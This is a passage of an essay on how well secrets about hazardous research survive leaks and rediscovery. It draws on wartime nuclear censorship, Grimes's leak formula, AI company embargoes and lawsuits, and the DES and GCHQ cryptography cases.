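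This censorship kept at least one crucial number secret. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. Pegram asked Fermi not to publish the value. German scientists then measured carbon, got the wrong result, and turned to deuterium, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. A German who had guessed that the Americans were hiding something about reactors would still not have known that carbon worked.

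### What Flerov noticed

Georgy Flerov had reason to read American physics journals closely because in 1940 he had co-discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. In the popular version of his story, told for instance in Scientific Russia's anniversary note on him, he was a Red Army lieutenant when some foreign journals happened to reach him in 1942. He saw that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects, concluded that the West was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

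Historians accept the main facts. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations had helped to start the British bomb project, retold them in his 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books. Flerov had already failed to interest his colleagues and Soviet officials in resuming nuclear research. The missing papers made him more determined, and he wrote to Stalin in April 1942. Peierls says that Flerov was right to infer a secret project but that it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference.

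Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research. An agent in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) in an account of Holloway's book. Moscow also obtained a copy of the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee judged such a bomb feasible, almost certainly from the spy John Cairncross. Stalin's security chief, Lavrenti Beria, suspected that the reports of British and American work were a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*. In September 1942 the Soviet leadership ordered scientists to resume uranium research, but it kept the programme small until 1945. A letter about missing papers may have made the spies' reports more credible, since it did not depend on trusting any agent, but it contained little that Stalin's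 government had not already heard.

The missing papers were also weaker evidence than the story suggests. Breit's committee was one of several set up to control publication in every field of possible military interest. Smyth adds that war work soon occupied most American physicists, so the committee had hardly anything left to censor. Flerov could have seen the same thing at home. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because physicists had gone to do war work, and the Soviet Union had no bomb project at the time.

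Suppose Flerov had put the chance of an American bomb project at 20 per cent, and that such a project would certainly have emptied the journals of fission papers. If in peacetime the papers had only a 5 per cent chance of disappearing for some other reason, their absence would have raised his estimate to 83 per cent. If the war raised that chance to 50 per cent, his estimate should have risen only to 33 per cent. Flerov was right about the project, but someone reading the same journals could reasonably have stayed in doubt.

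The Americans barely hid the fact that they were withholding research. In August 1941 the *New York Times* reported that the president of the National Association of Science Writers had complained about censorship of news on uranium-235, the form of uranium suited to a bomb. "No scientist dares discuss what he is doing," he protested. During the war, TIME reported that all American scientific publications were under voluntary censorship and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. Breit and his colleagues were protecting findings, and they accepted that people would notice the missing papers.

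### A bomb in a science fiction magazine

American journalists could still speculate freely about atomic energy in the summer of 1941, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, but by June 1943 the press had already gone quiet. The New York Review of Science Fiction found that between Pearl Harbor and 1944, the *New York Times* mentioned a racehorse called Atom Smasher more often than actual atom smashers. On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship sent a confidential note to some 13,000 newspapers and every radio station in the country, asking them not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles) or any of nine substances, including uranium. Thousands of editors therefore knew that the government cared about the subject.

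The March 1944 issue of *Astounding Science-Fiction* carried "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a commando sent to destroy an enemy's atomic bomb. The story explained at length how such a bomb might work, often repeating what the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, had written to Cartmill. An army counter-intelligence officer visited Campbell on 8 March. Other officers investigated Cartmill, recorded the return addresses on his mail and had his letter carrier question him about the story. They found that he and Campbell had used only public information. Berger (1984) notes that the bomb in the story would not have worked.

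The officers then had to decide whether to stop Campbell from printing more. An intelligence official at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project purified uranium, worried that the story had gathered scattered public facts in one place. But regular readers might wonder why a magazine that had run so many stories about atomic weapons had suddenly stopped. Campbell argued that *Astounding* should be allowed to continue, according to a book passage reposted by 1000Kitap. The passage also claims that some Germans, including the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, were following the magazine. The officials sent Campbell a stern letter anyway, and he published no more atomic war stories over the following year.

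The censors probably gave away less than Campbell's argument implies, because they were enforcing a rule that covered every story on the subject, accurate or absurd. In April 1945 they asked the publishers of the Superman newspaper strip to drop references to atomic energy, after a storyline in which Superman walked unharmed out of a cyclotron's beam. Since they objected even to that, their objection to "Deadline" didn't prove that Cartmill had got anything right. If they had pursued only the plausible stories, a German reader could have used the gaps to work out which ideas were sound.

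### The government vouches for an article

In 1979 the American government objected to an article because it was accurate. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and tours of weapons factories, and had written them up for *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin. The magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the draft contained secret information and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government went to court.

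In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop publication of Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. American courts very rarely forbid publication in advance, so the government had to show that the article would do serious harm. Its lawyers also had to persuade the judge that Morland was substantially right, since a description of a bomb that couldn't work would help nobody build one. Government experts swore that the article went well beyond anything already in print. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let just anyone build one.

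The government filed some of its evidence in secret, but by suing, it implied to anyone who later read the article that Morland's theory was correct. Without the case, a foreign weapons designer who came across the theory would have had to wonder whether an amateur had guessed correctly. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that covered much of the same ground. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue, about half a year later than it would have without the lawsuit.

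The Department of Energy could have returned the draft with a standard statement that it never comments on the accuracy of articles about weapons. That would have confirmed nothing, but it would have let the article appear in the spring. An AI company faces the same choice if a journalist or former employee is about to publish a method it considers dangerous. Demanding the removal of a particular paragraph shows which one matters, so it makes sense only if the company expects to succeed.

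### Commercial secrecy as cover

AI companies have begun to hold back papers too. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and reviews in which authors had to convince several colleagues. They mostly attributed the changes to competition. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and rivals had built businesses on it. One current researcher could not imagine the company publishing such a paper now.

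The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, is a rough measure of what companies disclose about the models they sell. It scores developers out of 100 for disclosure on matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though changes in the questions and the list of companies may explain part of the fall. The index also doesn't count research papers, so it cannot show whether papers on a particular subject have stopped appearing, as Flerov noticed.

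None of this is good evidence that a laboratory has found something dangerous. A company would also stop publishing if it had found something profitable, if its project had failed, or if its team had moved on to a product. Even a company's own explanation may leave its motive unclear. When OpenAI withheld the size, training data and training method of its GPT-4 model in 2023, it cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. An outsider could not tell how much each reason counted, or whether either alone would have been enough.

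This ambiguity is the best argument that an AI company can plausibly deny having a dangerous result. Suppose that a laboratory withholds 40 results for commercial reasons for every one that it withholds as dangerous. Somebody who learns only that it has withheld a particular result should put the chance that the result is dangerous at about 2 per cent. In 1939 most physicists published whatever they found, and Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, so a physicist who kept an experiment secret had some explaining to do. MIRI had to adopt a special policy to make its silence look ordinary. A company with competitors needs no such announcement, and its denials become more plausible as the whole industry discloses less.

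Citing commercial secrecy is a less effective cover against rivals than against the public. A journalist wants to know whether a hidden result is dangerous, and commercial secrecy obscures that. A competitor is looking for anything valuable, and a method that makes training fifty times cheaper is valuable whether or not it is dangerous. If a laboratory's papers on an unusual kind of training data suddenly stop, the competitor may decide that the idea works and assign engineers to it without considering the danger. The papers might also have stopped because the idea failed, but that is less likely if the laboratory is still hiring in the same area.

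The company must also treat its dangerous results exactly like its commercial ones. Most papers withheld under a six-month embargo eventually appear. Outsiders who know roughly what a team was working on in January can look for its papers in the autumn, and dangerous results will make up a larger share of the projects still missing than they did of the embargoed papers. Extra locks and a separate access list would narrow the search in the same way for anyone who could see them. To avoid this, the company would have to keep some harmless, unprofitable results secret for as long as the dangerous ones and protect them equally, even though its researchers would gladly publish them.

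## How secrets leave with people

A laboratory that guards its harmless results as carefully as its dangerous ones can mislead outsiders, but its own staff know more, and they talk and change jobs. They can reveal a result's existence much more easily than its content, because a single remark can show that it exists. An employee of the laboratory with the fifty-times-cheaper method might say only, "I can't talk about it, but you'd be amazed how cheap this has become." Someone in the accounts department who has seen the computing bills could say this without understanding the method.

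Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that such a method exists, then hears the remark from a former employee who would be ten times as likely to make it if the method existed as if it did not. The rival's estimate rises to about 53 per cent.

### A formula for leaks

Conjecture's calculation with 30 employees left out time. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, put it in. Grimes, a physicist then at Oxford, wanted to show that a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would need far more silent people than anyone could rely on. His formula is

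L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N)).

Here *L* is the probability that the secret has leaked after *t* years, *N* is the number of people who know it, and *p* is the probability that any one of them leaks it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The expression exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all *N* people stay quiet for a year, which is the same calculation as Conjecture's. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one of them leaks it. Grimes uses this as the average number of leaks per year and assumes that leaks happen independently and at a steady rate. A single leak is enough to end the secret, and the formula doesn't account for outsiders who work it out for themselves.

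Grimes's estimates of *p* ranged from roughly 0.000004 to 0.00025. If 1,000 people know a secret for five years, the chance of a leak is about 2 per cent at the lowest value and about 67 per cent at the highest. The last column of the table takes Conjecture's lowest assumed chance that a person talks, 1 per cent, and treats it as a yearly chance.

| People who know | *p* = 0.000004 | *p* = 0.00025 | *p* = 0.01 |
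|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.06% | 4% | 73% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 22% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 67% | 99% |

Grimes's formula treats a yearly probability, which cannot exceed 1, as a rate, which can. As a result, it never puts the chance of a leak in the first year above 63 per cent, even if a million people know the secret. This hardly matters for a small group, but it makes the formula understate the risk for a very large one.

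### Where the estimates come from

Grimes derived *p* from three scandals that insiders exposed. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, the American National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years. At the FBI's forensic laboratory, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unsound methods before the matter became public, about six years after the bureau learned of it. Grimes put the number of people involved at 30,000 for PRISM, 6,700 for Tuskegee and 500 for the FBI case. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of leaking by the time it did, and solved for *p*. The result was about 4 in a million for both PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI case.

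Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called the head counts guesswork. The figure for PRISM is the agency's entire workforce, although perhaps only hundreds of people knew. This objection is serious because the PRISM and FBI secrets lasted equally long in Grimes's data, so the sixtyfold gap between their values of *p* comes entirely from the head counts. If Grimes had assumed that 500 people knew about PRISM, the two values would have been identical.

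Grimes deliberately chose high head counts to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt, which lowers his estimates of *p*. He acknowledges that using only exposed secrets raises them, because nobody can count the people who kept a secret that never came out. Robbins adds that none of the three exposed secrets involved a group of 10 or 20, about the size a careful laboratory would want. Tuskegee was barely a secret, since the doctors had reported on their study in medical journals, though hardly anybody outside medicine took notice for 25 years.

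Hazardous research also differs from the scandals in ways that could make it either less or more likely to leak. Snowden and Whitehurst thought they were exposing wrongdoing, whereas a researcher who believes that secrecy prevents a disaster has less reason to talk. But Snowden and Whitehurst had to persuade the public with evidence, and an indiscreet remark about a breakthrough takes far less effort. So no one has a trustworthy value of *p* for an AI laboratory, and the percentages in the table are illustrations rather than forecasts.

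The formula is still useful for comparing arrangements. When leaks are unlikely, *L* is close to *p* × *N* × *t*, so telling twice as many people is about as risky as keeping the secret for twice as long. Grimes works out how many people can share a secret if the chance of a leak stays below 5 per cent. With his lowest *p*, the limit is about 2,500 people for five years, or half as many for ten. With his highest *p*, the limit is only 42 people for five years and 21 for ten. He concludes that secrets survive mostly because few people hold them, and less because those people are unusually discreet.

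### People who leave still know

So far *N* has stayed the same, but laboratories replace their staff, and people who leave don't forget what they learned. The number who have ever known a secret can therefore only grow, apart from deaths. The original paper mishandled such changes. A reader called nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, noticed that some of its curves showed the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, as if a leaked secret could become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time:

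L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ (1 − (1 − p)^N(s)) ds),

where *N(s)* is the number of people who know at time *s*. The results for a constant number of people, including those above, did not change.

The corrected version of *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) estimates that a hoax would be exposed much sooner if the group keeping it secret kept growing. If about 53,000 employees of public health bodies were involved, the chance of exposure would reach 50% after 171 weeks. If every new author of a COVID paper also had to be involved, it would reach 50% after 50 weeks.

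The number of people who know a laboratory's secret grows more slowly. Suppose 200 people know about a result, and each year 40 of them leave and 40 newcomers learn of it. After five years 400 people have known, and after ten years 600. With *p* at 0.00025, the chance of a leak within ten years is 61 per cent, against 39 per cent if the original 200 had all stayed. This assumes that people are as discreet after leaving as before. Some will be less discreet, because they no longer owe the company much and their new colleagues work on the same problems. For others, what they know will be out of date after a few years.

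### What the law protects

Trade-secret law gives companies some control over what their former employees take with them. It covers specific information that is valuable because others don't have it and that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Source code qualifies, and a training recipe may too, but general skill does not. A researcher who has spent two years learning which experiments are worth running is free to use that judgement at their next employer.

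Many AI companies are in California, which does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. In some other states, an employer can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that California's courts reject this "inevitable disclosure" doctrine because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a ban on competing. A former employer in California has to show that somebody acquired, disclosed or used a trade secret, and it isn't enough that the employee knows one that would be useful in the new job.

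Eight employees of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching them to get xAI's secrets and alleging that two had taken source code and other confidential material. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026), she found that xAI had pointed to eight people changing employers at about the same time but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

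xAI tried again with a narrower claim, that the engineer Xuechen Li had revealed how it trained Grok 4 when he presented his work to OpenAI's recruiters. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026), xAI needed the court to infer that OpenAI's engineers had noticed the word "confidential" on a slide, taken it to mean confidential to xAI, and realised that the material was a trade secret and not merely sensitive. Each step had an innocent explanation. The judge also held that an employer does not "acquire" a secret by passively receiving what a candidate volunteers. She dismissed the case for good in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that otherwise any employer who asked about a candidate's past work might be liable. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than a million dollars of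 its legal fees.

Accusers have a stronger case when they can show that someone copied files. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. Apple alleges similar copying in a suit it filed against OpenAI in July 2026. Mondaq reports that Apple accuses a former engineer of keeping a company laptop, using a flaw in the login system to reach shared folders after he had left, and downloading confidential files. No court had tested these allegations when Apple filed the suit.

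In practice, the law protects a recipe fairly well, a finding less well and the existence of a result hardly at all. Copying files leaves a record that investigators can find months later, but a comment in a job interview usually leaves none. Saying "we got that to work" may not reveal any technique that a court would recognise as a secret. A non-disclosure agreement can forbid such a comment, but the company can act only if it finds out. American law also lets employees disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence when reporting a suspected crime.

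Suing also draws attention to the secret, as the American government found when it sued *The Progressive*. Anyone who read about xAI's second complaint learned that the company considered its training techniques for Grok 4 worth stealing. That may not matter to a company whose methods everybody already assumes are valuable.

### Q*, Strawberry and Mythos

OpenAI's work on reasoning became public knowledge long before the company released any of it. In November 2023, in the week when OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery they feared could threaten humanity. Reuters named the project as Q* (pronounced "Q star") and said its model could solve some school-level mathematics problems, but did not explain how. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge quoted a source who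 said the board never received one. When The Verge asked Altman about Q* a week later, he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak". His use of the word "leak" suggested that the story was at least partly true.

In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry, citing an internal document and a person familiar with the matter. The person said the way Strawberry worked was a closely held secret even inside OpenAI. This source could reveal that the secret existed, perhaps without knowing what it was. OpenAI released o1, the first model from this work, in September 2024, ten months after the first reports.

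The Q* story also shows the weakest assumptions in Grimes's formula, that the risk of a leak is constant over the years and that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's. Q* reached the newspapers in a week when most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to resign and journalists were calling anyone who might explain why. In a crisis, many people become more talkative at once, so a secret kept through several quiet years may then leak.

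In March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had left a draft announcement of an unreleased model called Mythos in a data store that anyone could search. The draft called the model a large advance and warned of its skill at hacking. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its website software, a mistake someone could make without knowing anything about how to train a model. It confirmed that it was testing a new model, which it announced the following month. No one could have rebuilt Mythos from the draft, but competitors learned what it could do and that Anthropic was worried about it.

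### Smaller groups

A company can lower *N* by telling fewer employees. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", under which staff could see only the projects they belonged to. While the company was developing o1, employees were supposed to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in a shared office.

A tent hides a project's content better than its existence, because colleagues outside can see the tent. Suppose 20 people know how a method works, and 400 others know only that those 20 have stopped talking about their work. If each person's yearly chance of leaking, *p*, is 0.00025, the chance that the method leaks within five years is about 2 per cent. The chance that the project's existence leaks is about 39 per cent, and probably higher, since people guard a vague impression less carefully than a technique. Conjecture's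 rule that any employee could mention secret projects would help here only if most tents held something harmless.

Some large secrets have held. Nearly 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, by the end of the Second World War, and the British public did not learn until 1974 that its staff had been reading Germany's most secret messages. If all 10,000 had known this, the secret would have had about a 31 per cent chance of lasting those 29 years at Grimes's lowest *p*, and practically none at his highest. But most of them had seen only a small part of the work, so fewer understood its purpose. They had also signed the Official Secrets Act, and many felt a strong duty to keep quiet.

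The same secret reached Moscow during the war. John Cairncross, the spy who had probably supplied the Maud Report, worked at Bletchley for a time and passed decoded German messages to the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence learned Bletchley's secret in less than three years, although it stayed out of the newspapers for three decades. Bletchley's record is therefore less encouraging for a laboratory mainly worried about hostile states than for one worried about the press.

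Good examples from AI are harder to find. MIRI's unpublished research has stayed secret since 2018, but few people knew it, and it isn't clear that anyone tried hard to get it. A laboratory that has completely hidden a result's existence would not appear on any list of examples, so the known cases overstate how often such secrets leak, by an amount no one can measure.

### What AI researchers expect

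For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that can do AI research. Most worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies or universities. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for their own use. Of the 20 who gave a clear view of what companies would do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and only a fifth expected a public release. These proportions are rough because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues used an AI system to sort the answers.

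The most common reason for keeping a model internal was to avoid helping competitors, which came up in 12 interviews. Ten interviewees mentioned the shortage of computing power, since selling access to a model leaves a company less capacity for its own research. Only six mentioned security or the danger of the capability spreading. If the interviewees are right, commercial secrecy will continue to help hide dangerous results.

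The interviewees also thought news of such models could get out, since insiders might leak milestones and the industry likes to boast. A startup founder thought models were less likely to stay secret than people assume, because laboratories have to raise billions of dollars a year and investors want to see progress. A company under that pressure may deliberately reveal that its best work exists. Three interviewees doubted that laboratories could keep an advantage at all, given staff mobility, espionage and the chance that others make the same discovery independently.

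Companies can keep models internal and still have news of them leak. Strawberry was an internal project, and outsiders knew about it. Two interviewees named a company's decision to keep its models to itself as a milestone to watch for, much as Flerov watched for missing papers. One researcher at a nonprofit thought the main danger of internal models was that outsiders would know less about them. Leaks would reduce that danger only slightly, because a regulator who hears that a model exists still doesn't know what it can do.

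### Secrecy as delay

Security practitioners often see secrecy as a way to slow the spread of information, because anything interesting that more than a few people know tends to leak eventually. Information also tends to spread in jumps. A finding may stay within one team for a year, then reach someone at a large competitor who sees why it matters, and within days half that company knows.

On this view, a small safety organisation that withholds its work can slow down its allies more than the people it is worried about. Its allies have to piece the work together from rumours, and it can't brief everyone who needs to know because it doesn't know who they are. A large company or a government that obtains the same work can circulate it internally and keep secret whatever it builds from it.

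Delaying the spread of knowledge can be worthwhile if somebody uses the time. Researchers who find a flaw in widely used software commonly give the manufacturer about 90 days to repair it before they publish. Anthropic similarly gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so they could fix weaknesses in their software. Employers also pay for delay. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing researchers in Britain, where courts sometimes enforce non-compete agreements, to stay away from competitors for up to a year.

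Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads in AI last months rather than years, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He uses this to argue against sacrificing safety rules for speed, but short leads also limit what a laboratory can gain by staying silent, because a secret is of little use once a competitor has reached the same result.

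Hiding progress can itself be dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which countries develop AI slowly because each threatens to sabotage the others' projects. For the threats to work, security has to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see one another's progress. A laboratory that hid a breakthrough might set off the race that the threats were holding back. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, don't recommend this arrangement and doubt that it would be stable.

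A short period of deniability can bring most of the benefit of a long one. Suppose a rival would take 12 months to find the cheaper method unaided, but only 6 months once it knew the method existed. If the laboratory immediately announced that the method existed, the rival would have it in month 6. If that fact leaked after 3 months, the rival would have the method in month 9. A leak after 6 months would make no difference, because the rival would find the method by month 12 anyway. The laboratory therefore needs to hide the method's existence for only six months, and the formula suggests a small group could do so. If 30 people know, the chance of a leak within six months is about 0.4 per cent with Grimes's highest *p*, and 12 per cent even if each person has a 1 per cent chance of talking in a year.

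## Which secrets can be contained, and how fast others rediscover the rest

In that example, the rival would need 12 months to find the cheaper method on its own. That time depends on what the rival already knows and how hard it is looking, so the laboratory cannot lengthen it by keeping its own staff quiet.

A contained secret is a specific item that few people need to hold, such as a file, a formula or the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system). It is much safer from rediscovery than a body of knowledge, which consists of methods, insights and skills spread over many people and can often be derived by outsiders from published work. A company can protect a file with a password, but it can't stop competent readers of the literature from reaching the same conclusions.

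Most secrets in AI fall somewhere between a file, which can be copied, and a conclusion, which others can reach on their own. Grimes's formula covers one reason secrets get out, the number of people who must know them. The form of the secret also matters. A thief can copy a file perfectly in minutes, while a skill takes months to pass on but moves with the person who has it. A secret that published papers nearly imply will not last long if many people are working on the same problem. If the company sells a product based on the secret, every customer can study that product.

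| Secret | Who has to hold it | How an outsider could get it | What a product reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The few people who manage the computers | Theft, or training a similar model at full cost | What the model can do, but not the numbers |
| Training recipe | The team that trains the model | Copied files, hiring, or many experiments | Hints, such as the price, speed and style of the answers |
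| General insight | Everyone who plans the research | A conversation, or thinking hard about published work | Often enough to guess it |
| The fact that an approach works | Anyone who has seen the results | A single remark | Nearly everything |

Weights are the easiest of these to contain, since no rival will independently arrive at exactly the same numbers, but they still leak easily. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The company had planned to release them eventually, so it may not have guarded them closely.

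Cryptographers have long tried to make their secrets as small as possible. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Its users then need to hide only a short key, which they can change after a theft. Like a key, model weights fit in a file, but changing them after a theft doesn't help, because the stolen copy still works. Hall and colleagues also point out that hiding a flaw in a system doesn't stop somebody else from finding it. Hiding a training method doesn't prevent rediscovery either, because the method works for anyone who happens to try it.

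### The attack IBM knew about

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977. By 1974 the designers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers of this kind. They called it the "T attack", and it is now known as differential cryptanalysis. In Coppersmith (1994), *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, one of the designers explained why they had kept the attack secret.

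DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round it combines part of the message with bits of the secret key, using an operation called XOR that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. It then passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes. An attacker who doesn't know the key cannot follow a single message through this process. But suppose the attacker has two messages encrypted, *a* and *b*, that differ in a known way. Both are combined with the same key bits *k*, and

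(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b.

The key has cancelled out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box without knowing either input. Some output differences are much more likely than others. In Coppersmith's example, 32 pairs of inputs share a certain difference, and eight of them produce the same output difference. If the pairs were spread evenly over the 16 possible output differences, only two would. By tracing likely differences through the rounds for a huge number of message pairs, the attacker can work out the key.

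IBM designed the S-boxes and the connections between them to make such patterns rare. To attack the full cipher, someone would need a machine that holds the key to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which is hopeless in practice. IBM published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the designers concluded that giving the reasons would reveal the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and weaken America's lead over other countries.

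People noticed the missing explanation, and many guessed that IBM or the NSA had built a hidden weakness into DES. IBM was in fact hiding how it had strengthened DES against a new method of attack. The suspicion was unpleasant for the designers, but it probably helped protect their secret, because critics looking for a trap door had less reason to suspect that such a method existed.

NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* credits DES with doing more than anything else to galvanise cryptanalysis, since "now there was an algorithm to study". Outside researchers reconstructed several of the cipher's design rules from the published S-boxes alone. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis to break a simple version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a stronger version. That July, *Differential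 Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described how to break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer.

IBM and the NSA therefore had the technique to themselves, as far as anyone outside knows, for about 16 years. They kept their knowledge of it secret slightly longer. Biham and Shamir report in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith told them shortly before their book went to the publisher, after 18 years of silence. The technique was already public by then, so his admission did not expose it.

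The sixteen years of secrecy are weak evidence that an AI laboratory could keep a secret that long, because few people outside governments were studying ciphers in 1974. Once more people were, den Boer, Murphy, and Biham and Shamir all arrived at the same ideas within about two years. AI already has thousands of researchers at competing companies.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

British government cryptographers had a far shorter monopoly on a more important discovery. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces struggled to distribute keys in vast quantities. James Ellis worked on this problem in the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that protects British communications. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, thought it obvious that secure messages needed a shared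 secret, so nobody looked for an alternative.

Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell Telephone laboratories. The report proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line, to drown out the speaker for any eavesdropper, and then subtract it. Because the recipient took part in the encryption, they needed no secret from the speaker. Ellis wondered one night in bed whether ordinary written messages could work the same way, and within a few minutes he had proved that they could in theory. He circulated the proof inside GCHQ in January 1970, but it relied on impossibly large tables, and he didn't know enough number theory to find a practical version.

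In November 1973, Clifford Cocks found an encryption scheme in which the recipient chooses two large prime numbers and sends the sender only their product, *N*. The sender raises the message to the power *N*, divides by *N* and sends back the remainder. If the primes are 7 and 11, *N* is 77. To encrypt the message 2, the sender divides 2⁷⁷ by 77 and sends the remainder, 18. The recipient uses the two primes to work out how to decrypt it, which here means cubing 18 and dividing by 11 to get a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper would first have to split *N* into its primes, which nobody knows how to do quickly when the primes are hundreds of digits long. Malcolm Williamson wrote up a different scheme in January 1974, and later a simple way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

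Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this, presented the general idea at an American conference in June 1976. In November they published the same method that Williamson had found for agreeing on a key. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the cipher now called RSA, of which Cocks's is a special case. GCHQ made its work public only in 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that GCHQ began putting the original papers on the internet that December and that Diffie accepted its claim.

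GCHQ's monopoly on a practical public-key cipher had lasted less than three and a half years, but GCHQ kept quiet about having been first for another two decades. Diffie heard rumours and, according to Simon Singh's *The Code Book* (1999), visited Ellis in 1982 to ask about them. Ellis gave a guarded reply that more or less confirmed them. Most people never thought to ask, because they already had the method and gained nothing from learning who else had known it. A secret of this sort becomes easier to keep as it becomes less important, whereas a laboratory with a hazardous result would want its secret to last while the knowledge is still dangerous.

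Secrecy may also have limited what GCHQ did with the discovery. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British missed many of its uses, including digital signatures, because a military organisation doesn't have the problems of businesses and private citizens. He goes too far when he adds that they didn't see it as a way to manage keys, since Ellis says this was the problem he started from. But Ellis's history doesn't mention signatures, which is consistent with Schneier's claim that the British missed them.

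### Three physicists and a library

Cocks and Rivest needed only mathematics, but building a bomb also takes materials and workshops. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California set out to learn how far a small country could get with the published literature. It hired two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about this "Nth Country Experiment".

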